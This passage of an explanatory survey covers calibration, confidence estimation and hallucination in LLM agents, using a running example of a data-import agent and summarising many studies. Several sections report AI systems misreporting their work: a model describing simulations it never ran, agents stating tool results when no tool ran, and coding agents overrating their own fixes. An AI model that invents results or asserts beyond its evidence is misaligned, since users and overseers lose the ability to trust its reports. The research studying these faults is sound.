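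### Poor calculation or poor assumptions

An agent can reach a bad posterior by calculating badly, or by calculating well from a bad prior or likelihood. Suppose the import agent never thinks of the request limit. It may then assume that a request times out only 10% of the time when the service is up, instead of 60%. Each timeout now has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and three of them, which it treats as independent, give odds of

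1/4 × 9 × 9 × 9 ≈ 182,

or a probability of 99.5% for D. The success from the second account divides these odds by 18, which leaves D at 91%. The agent has followed Bayes' rule perfectly and nobody could make a Dutch book against it, but it would still cancel the import.

Current models can often do the calculation itself. In the main part of their study, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave the model the prior and the exact probabilities of every result, let it choose experiments, and compared its credences with the exact Bayesian answer. In another task, a version of Twenty Questions about animals, they calculated the right answer from the model's own judgements of how likely each reply was for each animal.

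Five models that had to answer without first reasoning did badly at both. By the end, their credence in the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Reasoning greatly improved the results of the three models that could do it. In the simpler protein worlds, they came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. On Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten replies.

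A harder version of the protein worlds had no exact formula and needed a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer. The poor performance of models without reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what an agent with reasoning and tools can do. But in the protein worlds, the researchers supplied the numbers that the import agent would have to work out for itself.

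Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. In separate prompts, they asked the models to make decisions with stated losses, so they could tell whether a model lost because its probability was wrong or because it didn't act on the probability it had stated. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made perfect decisions when they could reason. With five, the Gemini and Claude models made errors that led to losses, mostly because their probabilities were wrong.

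Some of these errors probably arose because the models assumed that the outcome depended on which particular features a case had, when in the process that generated the tables it depended only on how many. The models' measured errors shrank when Sun and colleagues calculated the correct answers under that assumption. The prompt did not mention the rule, so the assumption was not unreasonable, and a wrong posterior is therefore not always a sign of poor reasoning.

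Priors can cause similar difficulties. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models gave a higher prior probability than people did to men being pilots, so their posteriors were higher too. Bayes' rule does not determine which prior is better. But the models' probabilities also changed when the researchers asked about the likelihoods first, while people's did not. That is a fault whatever the right prior is, because question order is not evidence about anyone's job.

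### Can training improve updating?

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trained models to update their beliefs by imitating a program that follows Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There were 624 possible users, each with fixed preferences that the model had to infer from the user's choices. The Bayesian program started with equal credence in every possible set of preferences and updated after each round.

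The researchers fine-tuned three small models in two ways. One version of each model imitated an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. Another imitated the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. They then measured how often each version chose the right flight from new sets of options:

| Model | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% |
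| Gemma 2 9B, oracle teaching | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian teaching | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian teaching | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian teaching | 55% | 68% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Choosing at random would be right a third of the time, so the original Gemma had learned almost nothing from the user's choices. Training on the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than training on an oracle's right answers, even though some of the guesses were wrong. After one round nobody could know what the user wants, so the oracle's answer often does not follow from the evidence, whereas the program's guess always does. Qiu and colleagues suggest that imitating these guesses teaches a model to remain uncertain for longer. The benefit carried over to hotel recommendations and to a shopping task with real products.

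These results don't establish that the trained models have anything like Bayesian credences. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) investigated this by probing the same models' internal states. They could recover an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of the Bayesian-taught Gemma, and a less accurate one from the oracle-taught Gemma. They then altered these internal states to represent different preferences, and checked whether the recommendations changed when they should and stayed the same when they should not. On a measure that balances these two requirements, the Bayesian-taught model scored 77% and the oracle-taught model scored 52%, which is close to chance.

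They also fed the preferences recovered by the probes into the exact formula for choosing a flight, so that only the model's beliefs could cause errors. This raised the Bayesian-taught model's agreement with the Bayesian program from 84% to 86%, and the oracle-taught model's from 69% to 78%. The Bayesian-taught model therefore makes nearly full use of the beliefs the probes can find, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from inaccuracies in those beliefs. However, the probes may miss some of what the model represents, which would make its beliefs look less accurate than they are.

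Bayesian teaching needs a program that can already calculate the right answer, at least for the training task. Nobody has such a program for all the reasons a data import might fail, and none of these studies tested whether a model taught on flights gets better at diagnosing faults.

Sun and colleagues tried a different method, reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To train accurate probabilities, they used the reward

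1 − (stated probability − correct probability)²,

which is highest when the two are equal. This improved the models' probabilities but did not reliably improve their decisions. Rewarding only good decisions improved those without making the stated probabilities more accurate. Training on both improved both, but the gains depended on asking for the answers in the same format as in training.

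## Confidence in an answer and in a whole task

Sun and colleagues compared a model's probability with the correct one, but on most real tasks nobody knows the correct probability. People can only find out afterwards whether the agent's answer was right, and one result is weak evidence about whether a confidence of 80% was appropriate. Researchers therefore assess confidence over many answers at once.

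### Calibration and discrimination

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define calibration as follows. Let *c* be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every *p* that it states.

An agent that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. For that, the agent needs discrimination, meaning that it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

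Three invented agents, each right on 50 of 100 questions, show how the two properties come apart:

| What the agent states | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 95% whenever it is right, 85% whenever it is wrong | 0.45 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 90% on half the questions (90% of them right), 10% on the rest (10% right) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

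To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width. One then takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. For the second agent this gives

0.5 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.45.

The result depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, the second agent's answers all fall into one bin, and its error becomes |0.5 − 0.90| = 0.40.

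The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (*c* − Y)², so lower is better, and for the second agent it is

0.5 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0)² = 0.36.

It depends on both calibration and discrimination. Anyone with a record of the second agent's past answers could easily fix its problem by reading its 95% as "right" and its 85% as "wrong", but no such conversion can help the first agent.

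### Where the number comes from

A confidence number can come from the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a simple way to get one for a whole run, which is to average the probabilities of all the tokens the agent wrote, leaving out a final step that only submits the answer, and then fit a curve that converts the average into a probability of success. The average measures how predictable the wording was to the model. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split among them, so each may get a modest share even if the model would always name Paris.

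A second source is the percentage a model states as its chance of success. This percentage may reflect anything in the model's context, as well as habits of expression from training, and it may not be the model's credence.

A third is agreement among repeated samples, which measures how stable an answer is. Here too, different wordings can hide agreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced, therefore groups the samples by meaning first. If a share *p*ₖ of the samples falls into group *k*, the entropy is

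H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Suppose ten runs on the failed import produce ten different sentences, of which eight mean that the service is down and two that the account is being limited. The semantic entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give ln 10 = 2.30, as if no two runs agreed. If all ten runs overlooked the request limit, the entropy would be 0 and the answer would still be wrong. The method also takes a lot of computation for agents, because each sample is a complete run, and it is hard to define when two actions are equivalent.

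Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, compared the three sources on research questions that required up to 80 tool calls. They used five openly available models, because the providers of closed models do not release the token probabilities they needed, and ran each model eight times per question. The percentage a model stated at its last step was the best guide from a single run, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Token measures were weaker in all 15 combinations of model and question set. Agreement across eight runs, which Li and colleagues tested on two models, beat stated confidence only on the expert-level exam questions.

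Coding agents were much worse judges of their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent running the same model then read the proposed change and estimated the probability that it was correct:

| Model | Succeeded | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
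| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The reviewing agents had read-only access, so they could not see test results. An agent that can run tests might do better. Differences between the tasks may also help explain the contrast with the research questions. A fact is often easy to confirm once someone has found it, while a plausible change to a program can fail in ways that reading the code does not reveal.

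Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell about equally on successful changes (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). Claude's fell more on failures (16 points) than on successes (8 points), which suggests that it found some real faults, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

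### From single steps to a whole task

Suppose a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and the agent is rightly 95% confident in each. The whole task succeeds with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If the agent notices every failure and retries once, with the same chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts do, with a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. The figure for the task becomes

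0.9975¹⁰ ≈ 97.5%.

The confidence in each first attempt is the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether the agent notices its failures, and the import agent did not.

Steps are also rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give a proof with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 25%, but the pair succeeds 50% of the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the step confidences are still perfect and the product is still 25%, but the pair never succeeds. In general, for steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation ρ,

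P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Multiplication is valid if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Confidence in single steps need not be that probability, and even the valid product gives the task's chances only if no later step can repair a failure. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration for a trajectory separately. After step *t*, the agent gives a probability R̂ₜ that the whole task will succeed, and calibration requires

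P(Y = 1 | R̂ₜ = *r*) = *r*, separately for every *t*,

where Y is now the success of the task.

They measured the effect of dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where a built-in planner shows whether a step has taken the agent further from its goal. With Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of avoiding such missteps, but the actual figure was 62%. Another experiment used chains of four unrelated quiz and arithmetic questions. The larger problem there was that multiplication compounded the models' overconfidence, and calibration errors grew from 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains.

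### What an average can hide

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed, then subtracted the share of runs that succeeded from these estimates. The tasks were ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with up to six steps.

| Model and task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|
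| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four models became more overconfident as the run went on, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. The first model's forecasts were too low at first and far too high by the end, a change that can't be seen from its standard calibration error of 0.125 over all steps. In ALFWorld, by contrast, confidence in single steps was too low throughout.

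Most runs still unfinished after 40 steps are going badly, and the agents do not seem to have treated their slow progress as a sign of likely failure. A formula that used only the step number separated successful from failed ALFWorld runs with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's own forecasts. Llama's forecasts scored 0.293, so higher confidence went with a lower chance of success. The step number was much less useful on HotpotQA, where most runs were very short.

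These results support a more general objection to calibration, that it describes a collection of answers when a user wants to know about one. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence in every diagnosis, and is right about 95% of network faults and 65% of billing faults. If the two are equally common, the agent is perfectly calibrated overall but 15 points off for each type of fault. When Lin and colleagues corrected Llama's forecasts using past results, the calibration error fell below 0.001, but only because nearly every corrected forecast was about 11%, the share of all forecasts that came from successful runs.

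Separate figures for each stage of a run or type of fault help, but each split leaves fewer cases to measure, and any one case may differ from the rest of its group. Calibration is still a useful minimum, because if an agent is right only 40% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, its user has no reason to rely on that number in any particular case.

### Tools and overconfidence

A tool can make an agent more accurate and also more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested Qwen2.5-3B in three versions: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use it. They compared the average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong:

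| Tool and questions | No tool | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Running code, AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues call search an evidence tool and a code interpreter a verification tool. They suggest that search results are noisy and inflate the agent's certainty, while running code gives definite feedback that can expose a mistake. In terms of the likelihood ratio, search results can be weak evidence because a search will often return relevant-looking text whether or not the agent's answer is true.

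However, the experiment used only one small model, and it does not isolate the effect of tool type, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were competition mathematics. The term "verification" also overstates what the code tool does. Agents using it were still at least 87% confident in wrong answers, and a program that runs without an error may have solved the wrong equation.

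### Learning from finished runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, leave the agent as it is and train a small separate program on records of its runs. The program reduces the token probabilities in a trajectory to 48 numbers, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and how many steps there were. It then estimates the probability of success as

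σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₄₈*x*₄₈ + *b*),

where the *x*'s are the features, the program learns the weights *w* and *b*, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With so few weights, a few hundred labelled runs can be enough. The best version compares with stated confidence as follows:

| Question set | ECE, stated | ECE, trajectory | AUROC, stated | AUROC, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
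| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the hardest set, the calibration error almost disappeared, but discrimination hardly improved. The program seems mainly to have learned that the agent usually fails on that set.

Training can also change the agent's own statements. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a Qwen2.5-7B agent state at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. The reward was the one that Sun and colleagues used, with the eventual outcome in place of the correct probability:

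reward = 1 − (*c* − Y)².

If the true probability of success is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)². The agent can influence only the last term, so it does best by stating *c* = *p*. In ALFWorld, four variants of this training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about a fifth of its tasks. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning to expect failure. But the confidence scores also became more informative. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful runs before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards.

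Hathidara then compared different attempts at the same task and found no clear improvement in telling successful attempts from failed ones. The ALFWorld agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks were too hard for it, but not to notice when a particular attempt was going wrong. In a second environment, TextWorld, there was some improvement in telling attempts apart during the first few steps.

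When training rewards both accuracy and calibration, some ways of combining the two rewards can let a wrong answer score as well as a right one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the agent then loses (*c* − Y)², where *c* is its confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0, a right answer scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer. Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward under which every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. Confidence adjusts the reward within those limits. This reward reduced the calibration error of search agents by up to 68% while keeping their accuracy competitive.

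### Passing uncertainty on

A good confidence estimate at one step doesn't help later if the agent saves only its conclusion, as the import agent did when it wrote D in its notes. Saving "D, 50%" would have been better, but the evening session would still have had no record of what the other 50% stood for.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, pass on a list of candidate answers instead. Each has a weight and a compressed copy of the model's internal state concerning it. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the weights. In one version the rule is

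new weight ∝ old weight × exp(adjustment),

which has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a learned factor in place of the likelihood. If the notes had given D and L equal weight, and the second account's success had counted 18 to 1 against D, the weights would have become about 5% and 95%.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions and two small models. One instance of the model answered from private evidence, then passed its result to another instance, which received further evidence. The method had the highest AUROC in all eight pairings of model and question set, and gave the most accurate answers. With Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the best of the four other methods. It used 61% fewer tokens on average than a method that involves passing on written explanations and reflecting on them.

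The method requires access to a model's internal states and may need retraining for each new model. The list of candidates also stays fixed after the first step. If the agent left the request limit off that list, it could at most move weight to a general "other" category, which would serve as a warning without identifying the cause. The handoffs came from question-answering exercises, so it is unclear how the method would perform in long tasks with actions.

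### Continue, check, ask or stop

A natural rule is to interrupt the agent whenever its risk of failure is high. But an interruption can also ruin a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a break-even point. If intervening rescues a share *r* of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share *d* of those that would have succeeded, it helps on balance only if the probability of failure is above

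*p*\* = *d* / (*r* + *d*).

With *r* = 30% and *d* = 10%, the threshold is 25%. With *r* = 20% and *d* = 40%, the threshold rises to 67%, so even a run that will probably fail may be better left alone. The paper recommends estimating both shares in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. If interventions spoil more runs than they rescue, it suggests running the task more than once and choosing among the results.

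The right response also depends on why the agent is uncertain and how much harm a mistake would do. Lin and colleagues compare an agent that is about to open the wrong file with one that is about to email the wrong person. The two errors may be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo. If the agent is missing a fact, it should look it up or run a test. If the request is ambiguous, it should ask the user, because a search won't settle what they meant. It makes sense for the agent to hand a decision to a person when its own expected loss is greater than the person's plus the burden of asking, so an agent that is 60% sure should not ask someone who would do no better.

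In the ALFWorld runs, the agents made their first mistake a fifth to a third of the way through, and their average confidence in that step was about 85%. They got back to where they had been before the mistake in about 60% of these runs, but completed the task in at most 10%, because they had used up too many of their 50 steps.

Confidence early in a task is also a weak warning of failure. Halfway through the research tasks that Li and colleagues studied, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. One reason is that the agents often changed direction, on average 8.5 times per run in the set with the longest runs, so their early confidence concerned lines of search that they later abandoned. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it midway.

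A restart works well for fixing a report that nobody has read yet, but it can't undo a missed import. Even when its confidence is high, an agent has reason to run a test that takes little effort before an action whose consequences a restart can't undo.

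## Hallucination as assertion without sufficient grounds

The import agent wrote "The service is down" in its notes, not "The service is probably down". Many researchers would call this a hallucination, but the word covers several faults. For example, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) use it in *Hallucinations in LLMs* for content that is incorrect, contradictory, or invented without a reliable basis. It helps to separate three faults, because they need different remedies.

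The simplest definition of hallucination is saying something false. This definition would include false statements that an agent has good evidence for, such as "The service is down" when the supplier mistakenly posted an outage notice ten minutes before the agent looked.

An agent can also say more than its evidence supports. The agent wrote "The service is down" in its notes after three timeouts from one account. The claim was false, but even if it had been true, those timeouts would not have justified it.

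Finally, an agent can report an action or observation that never happened. The import agent would have done this if it had written in the morning that the second account had also timed out. Such a report can even lead to the right conclusion, since the company would have gone ahead with the import if the agent had invented a success with the second account.

### Errors from error-free text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models produce plausible falsehoods. Their argument about pre-training shows that a model would make errors even if all its training text were true:

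1. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
2. Set a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The task is to tell them apart.
3. A language model can take this test. Its verdict on a text is "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise its verdict is "error".
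4. A model that often fails the test also often generates errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between how often the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| to its own output and how often it does so to the training text. It measures one kind of miscalibration. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling those probabilities up or down together would make the model fit the training text better.

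The inequality holds because both kinds of wrong verdict are linked to generated errors. A verdict of "valid" on an error means the model gives that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes generate it. Verdicts of "error" on many valid texts mean the model gives those texts a low probability, and a calibrated model produces low-probability texts about as often as they occur in training. When errors greatly outnumber valid texts, most of the low-probability texts it produces will be errors.

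Birthdays are a good example because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern helps find the right one. Kalai and Vempala had analysed such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the later paper extends the result to prompts and to "I don't know" answers. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it is Alan Turing's estimate of how often the next fact will be one that the model has never seen. The exact bound subtracts δ and some corrections, which come to about two percentage points with a hundred million training examples.

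Models can hallucinate even when the prompt contains the information they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word has only one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counts letters reliably. Models also hallucinate by repeating errors from their training text.

Kalai and colleagues do not claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only from a fixed list or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Their result applies to models that have only been through pre-training, so it doesn't explain why later training fails to teach models to admit ignorance.

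### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. This part of the argument also has four steps:

1. Developers tune their models to score well on popular benchmarks.
2. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This was true of nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined.
3. A model with a credence of *c* in its best answer therefore expects *c* points from answering and none from "I don't know".
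4. So tuning for high scores favours guessing, however unsure the model is.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *c* is above *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of answering at *c* = 0.6 | Value of answering at *c* = 0.8 |
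|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer as 2, but its formula gives 3. A model with 60% confidence should answer under ordinary grading, where answering has an expected score of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.75, it should output "I don't know", because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

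In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's authors, called the work "entirely theoretical". This matters more for the argument about benchmarks than for the one about pre-training, which is a theorem. Guessing raises a score under ordinary grading, but that does not establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from optimizing for benchmark scores. Other parts of training may also reward confident answers.

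The penalty also helps only if the model's credence is roughly right. An import agent that overlooks the request limit can reach a credence of 99.5% in D, as in the earlier calculation, and would then assert D even at a threshold of 0.9. Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because ideally it would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies from user to user. Kalai and colleagues reply that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the question states it.

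In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later borrowed part of this idea for a benchmark. They asked 14 models whether texts contained hallucinations, and gave half a point for "uncertain". This is a weak incentive for honesty, because the likelier of the two other options is right at least half the time, so choosing it scores at least as well on average. Even so, GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" for 92% of English descriptions of made-up people and things. For English records of agents' runs, it did so less than 1% of the time, although its accuracy there was only 72%. Models may find it easier to recognise an unfamiliar name than to notice that they have lost track of a long run.

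### Where an agent's hallucination begins

An agent can go wrong at several points before its final answer. Qiu and colleagues distinguish planning, tool use and the reading of results. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, add memory, as well as messages between agents.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Example from the import |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan depends on something invented | The agent plans to restore a backup that does not exist |
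| Tool use | The agent invents a tool or gives a real one wrong inputs | It sends its requests with another customer's account number |
| Reading results | It distorts or leaves out what the tool returned | It reports a timeout as a message that the service is closed for repairs |
| Memory | It stores or recalls something that did not happen | Its notes state that the supplier confirmed the outage |

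Repairing an agent requires finding where its error began. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They collected 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps each, and 443 of these trajectories ended in a plausible but wrong answer. The models had to find the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. In the import, this would be the step at which the agent concluded D from the timeouts, not the cancellation two sessions later.

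The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. It did best on reasoning errors (64.4%) and worst on tool-use errors (14.6%), where five commercial models averaged 11.6%. Longer runs were harder. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases by discarding every trajectory on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all agreed. The task is also hard for human annotators, who initially agreed on the step in only 77.9% of cases. When Qiu and colleagues planted errors in existing English trajectories, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro found the earliest faulty step in 76% of them, but planted errors may be easier to spot than ones that arise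 naturally.

AgentHallu counts a trajectory as hallucinated whenever its final answer is wrong, so it passes an agent that guesses correctly without any evidence and fails one that relies on a credible but mistaken document. Some of its categories, such as failing to call a necessary tool, do not involve asserting anything. The benchmark is therefore better described as a test of tracing errors than of finding unsupported claims.

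### Reports of tools that never ran

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) looked directly for invented tool results by running 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A program checked whether each agent had called the right tools with the right inputs, and whether the values in its answer came from the correct results.

In 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program only looked for words from a reference text, but 5.6% under the full check. The model used no tools in 94% of these runs. Word matching can still pass such runs because, for example, a forecast for Mumbai contains the word "Mumbai" whether or not the agent has looked up the weather.

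Across the 13 agents, the share of runs that reported a tool's result without any tool output ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum figures, because Gurram's rule missed roughly a third of the cases that a model acting as judge identified.

Much of the fabrication came from the interface. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model completed no tool call, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in a single piece of text. The scaffold accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this scaffold, but in 93.5% with an interface built for structured tool calls. A scaffold could prevent most of these cases by stopping the model's output after each tool call. The model also contributes, because it wrote a result before the tool had run, which GPT-4o never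 did in 50 runs with the same scaffold.

Gurram also tested what happens when a tool runs, but with a wrong input. After the agent wrote its first call, he changed one detail, for instance replacing London with Manchester. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and repeat the call. When three models judged the answers from the same runs against descriptions of the tasks, the measured rise was only 2.5 points.

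The checking program led Gurram to withdraw several claims from earlier versions of the study. One was that an error spreads from one stage of a run to the next with a probability of about 0.62. The measure was partly circular, because it used a wrong final answer as part of the evidence that an error had spread. He also withdrew the claim that an agent's ability to reject bad input is unrelated to its ability to recover from it.

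A third withdrawn claim was that a simple monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools. The monitor withheld an answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 answers. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, but withholding the same number of answers at random would be expected to catch about 130 errors, so the monitor had reduced wrong answers mainly by letting fewer answers through.

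### Rules for asserting, hedging and declining

Confidence alone is a poor guide to what an agent should assert if the confidence itself may be wrong. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, therefore proposes a rule that also takes provenance into account:

| Source of the claim | Confidence below 40% | From 40% to below 75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Decline to answer | Tentative | Assert |
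| A retrieved document | Tentative | Fairly confident | Assert |
| The agent's own inference | Decline to answer | Tentative | Fairly confident |
| The user, in this session | Tentative | Fairly confident | Fairly confident |

The confidence is the lower of the average token probability and the agreement among repeated answers. Under this rule, an import agent with a credence of 46% in D would write that the service may be down. Even an agent that had wrongly reached 99.5% could not state D as a fact, because it had inferred D itself. The label has to stay with the claim, because if the agent saves D without it and reads D back in the evening, D may look like a retrieved document, which the rule allows the agent to assert.

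Cochinescu tested the rule on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 60 facts about countries and their capitals. Compared with asserting everything, the rule cut confidently stated falsehoods from 8.7% to 1.8%, but the share of questions answered also fell, from 92.5% to 83.3%. A version that ignored provenance reduced the falsehoods to 3.1%, so using provenance added a gain of 1.3 percentage points, less than the two-point minimum Cochinescu had set in advance.

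Provenance also made the agent hedge unnecessarily. Its "fairly confident" answers were right 96.8% of the time, and most of them were inferences from a reliable table, such as which continent a capital is in. A valid inference from a well-supported premise deserves about as much confidence as the premise. D was weak because of the evidence behind the inference, which the label "inferred" alone does not record.

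The confidence estimate also mattered. When the rule used token probabilities alone, right answers tended to get weaker wording than wrong ones (AUROC 0.41). When it used agreement among repeated answers, right answers tended to get stronger wording (AUROC 0.66). Sixty facts are too few to rule out chance in either case.

### Faults that better rules cannot prevent

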